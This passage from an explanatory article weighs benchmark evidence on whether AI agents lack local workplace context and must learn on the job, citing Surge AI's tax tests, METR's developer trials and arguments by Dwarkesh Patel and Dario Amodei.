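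Agents' Last Exam, a test from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, covers a wider range of jobs, with more than 1,500 tasks from experts in 55 occupations. The College Fix, a news site about American universities, reports that every leading agent, including Fable 5, failed all the tasks in the hardest tier. The researchers say those tasks need sustained reasoning, deep expertise and reliable execution over a long time, so a lack of local knowledge is again only one possible cause of the failures.

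### The question the client didn't ask

Tax work depends on public rules and private records, and the adviser has to notice which rules matter to a client who may not know they exist. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) describes a test of 50 tax assignments, with a median of 30 files per assignment. Surge sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that models need more professional practice.

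In one assignment, a woman named Anna is planning to sell her condo. She moved out in August 2024 and asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Both of Anna's dates satisfy that rule. But the five years are counted back from the sale, so each month she waits removes a month of residence from the count. She stops qualifying after the end of August 2027, because a sale then has a five-year period that begins in August 2022, exactly two years before she moved out.

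GPT-6 Astra never mentioned this deadline in five attempts. The dates Anna asked about satisfied the rule, and Astra's advice about them was correct. But an experienced adviser would have mentioned the deadline, because house sales often fall through or drag on. Astra could evidently apply the rule to the dates in the question, but didn't apply it to a date nobody had asked about. A model that recommends walking to the car wash makes a similar mistake.

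Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the deadline in all five attempts. It had no more information about Anna than Astra did, so models can pick up at least some of an adviser's habits in ordinary training. On another assignment, Opus told a separating couple, without checking, that they weren't legally married, and based its advice about their retirement accounts on that claim.

To pass, an attempt has to meet at least 95 per cent of the criteria for its assignment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for Opus and 4.8 per cent for Astra. These figures are compatible with Epoch's 65 per cent, because a model could meet 90 per cent of the criteria on every assignment and still score zero under Surge's rule. A strict pass mark makes sense for a tax return, where one wrong figure can cost the client a penalty.

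Some assignments do depend on local knowledge. In one, the owner of a company that services grain and other silos believes that it operates only in Alabama, but a log of where its crews went shows jobs in five states, so it may owe taxes in all of them. The model has the log, but the owner's description gives it no reason to read the log closely, so it has to question that description first.

### Developers who knew their projects well

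In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known experiment on unwritten context. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24 per cent faster, but tasks with AI took them 19 per cent longer. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

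METR thought that unwritten knowledge of the projects was one likely reason. A long-standing contributor knows which odd-looking line of code protects an old customer's set-up and which kinds of change the other maintainers will refuse. The tools lacked this knowledge, so the programmers spent time correcting suggestions that would have looked fine to an outsider. But the trial couldn't separate this from other possible causes. The programmers were already very fast on their own projects, and the code was large and complicated. The tools were also often unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of their suggestions.

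That slowdown appears to have ended. In February 2026, METR published early results from a second trial, begun in the second half of 2025. Programmers from the original group took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less. Both margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they most wanted its help.

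AI programming tools have become much better at reading a project before changing it. Software projects also record an unusual amount of local knowledge. The code is there to read, the tests show what it must keep doing, and the record of past changes often explains why people made them. Few marketing departments keep anything comparable, so the gains in programming may not carry over to them as quickly.

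### Whether models have to learn on the job

One view is that an organisation can close the gap by giving models its documents and a place to keep notes. In his February article, Ho asked whether it could really be so hard to give a model context about his preferences and Epoch's outlook. In an interview the same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued more broadly that models may not need to learn on the job to do most of the work, because they bring a lot of general knowledge and can take in a million tokens at once, which he compared to days of human learning.

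A model can use a fact from a firm's document after seeing it once in its context, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of exposures to store a fact well in their parameters. The firm can also correct the document when something changes and keep it private from other firms.

If an employee reads and hears 20,000 words a day at work, or about 27,000 tokens, she takes in a million tokens in under two months. After that long on the same team, a model with a million-token context window has to rely on a selection or summary of the material, and whoever prepares it must guess what will matter later.

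Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that this is a serious obstacle. In his comparison, a teacher sends each saxophone student away at her first mistake, and the next student tries to play after only reading notes on what went wrong. Nobody learns this way, however good the notes are, because a player has to try, listen and adjust. Patel thinks people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements. His video editors became very good by noticing what his audience liked, without anyone designing an exercise for each part of the job.

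Patel grants that a model can pick up his preferences within a session. After he has rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, it makes better suggestions for the next ones. But the model loses what it learned when the session ends, and he doubts that a written summary can preserve it for work other than programming. A developer could train a copy of the model on the firm's own work, but most tasks provide only a few examples, and Patel points out that someone would have to repeat the training for each small task in each workplace.

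The evidence against relying on documents alone is fairly strong. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* includes HANDBOOK.md, a test in which agents must follow a 100-page company handbook while they work. The relevant policy is all in writing, yet the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores only 52.3 per cent. Examples alone can also fall short, as Fable's cluttered chart shows, and notes help only if the model consults them, as Luna's forgotten attendance policy showed. But people also overlook rules in long handbooks, and Surge's leaderboard gives no human score for comparison.

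Access to the right information seems to be enough for some explicit tasks, where there is little doubt about what counts as finished. In *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks*, Gjorgjievski (2026) connected Fable 5 to 17 office tools, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and it completed all 47 tasks. Gjorgjievski's employer, Composio, sells such connections.

Patel's claim that models learn poorly from experience also has some support. Ho's forty comments were the kind of feedback a new writer would get, but they didn't produce an article he could use. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly, and found little evidence that they improved with experience. Both results predate the current models, and playing a board game is only roughly comparable to office work.

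It doesn't follow that models must learn on the job before they can do office work reliably. Fable 5.1 makes acceptable basic charts for Epoch without ever having been an employee. Models have also become much better at unfamiliar professional work from one version to the next. These are their scores on two of Surge AI's other tests, which use the same kind of assignment as the tax one:

| Model | Finance | Healthcare |
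|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.5% | 25.2% |

None of these models had worked in the invented firms and clinics, so the gains must come from better general training or better use of the files. Developers may also have trained the newer models on similar assignments. That would fit Patel's account of how models improve. But if the skills carry over to firms that never supplied any data, it would weaken his claim that such training can't keep up with the variety of real jobs.

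The answer to the dispute therefore depends on the part of the job. A model should be able to learn from documents alone which spreadsheet is current and who approves charts. General training can teach a model to mention a deadline that the client didn't ask about. Learning on the job matters most for standards that people can apply but not write down, such as how much to leave out of a chart.

A model can also learn about the failed survey by asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as filling routine gaps from context and asking the user when the answer could change the result. Epoch's test gave each model only one attempt and nobody to ask, so it didn't measure how much models would gain from a colleague's answers or corrections. A more direct test of Patel's claim would have a model and a new designer each make twenty charts in sequence, give both the same comments on each chart,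 and compare how much they had improved by the last.
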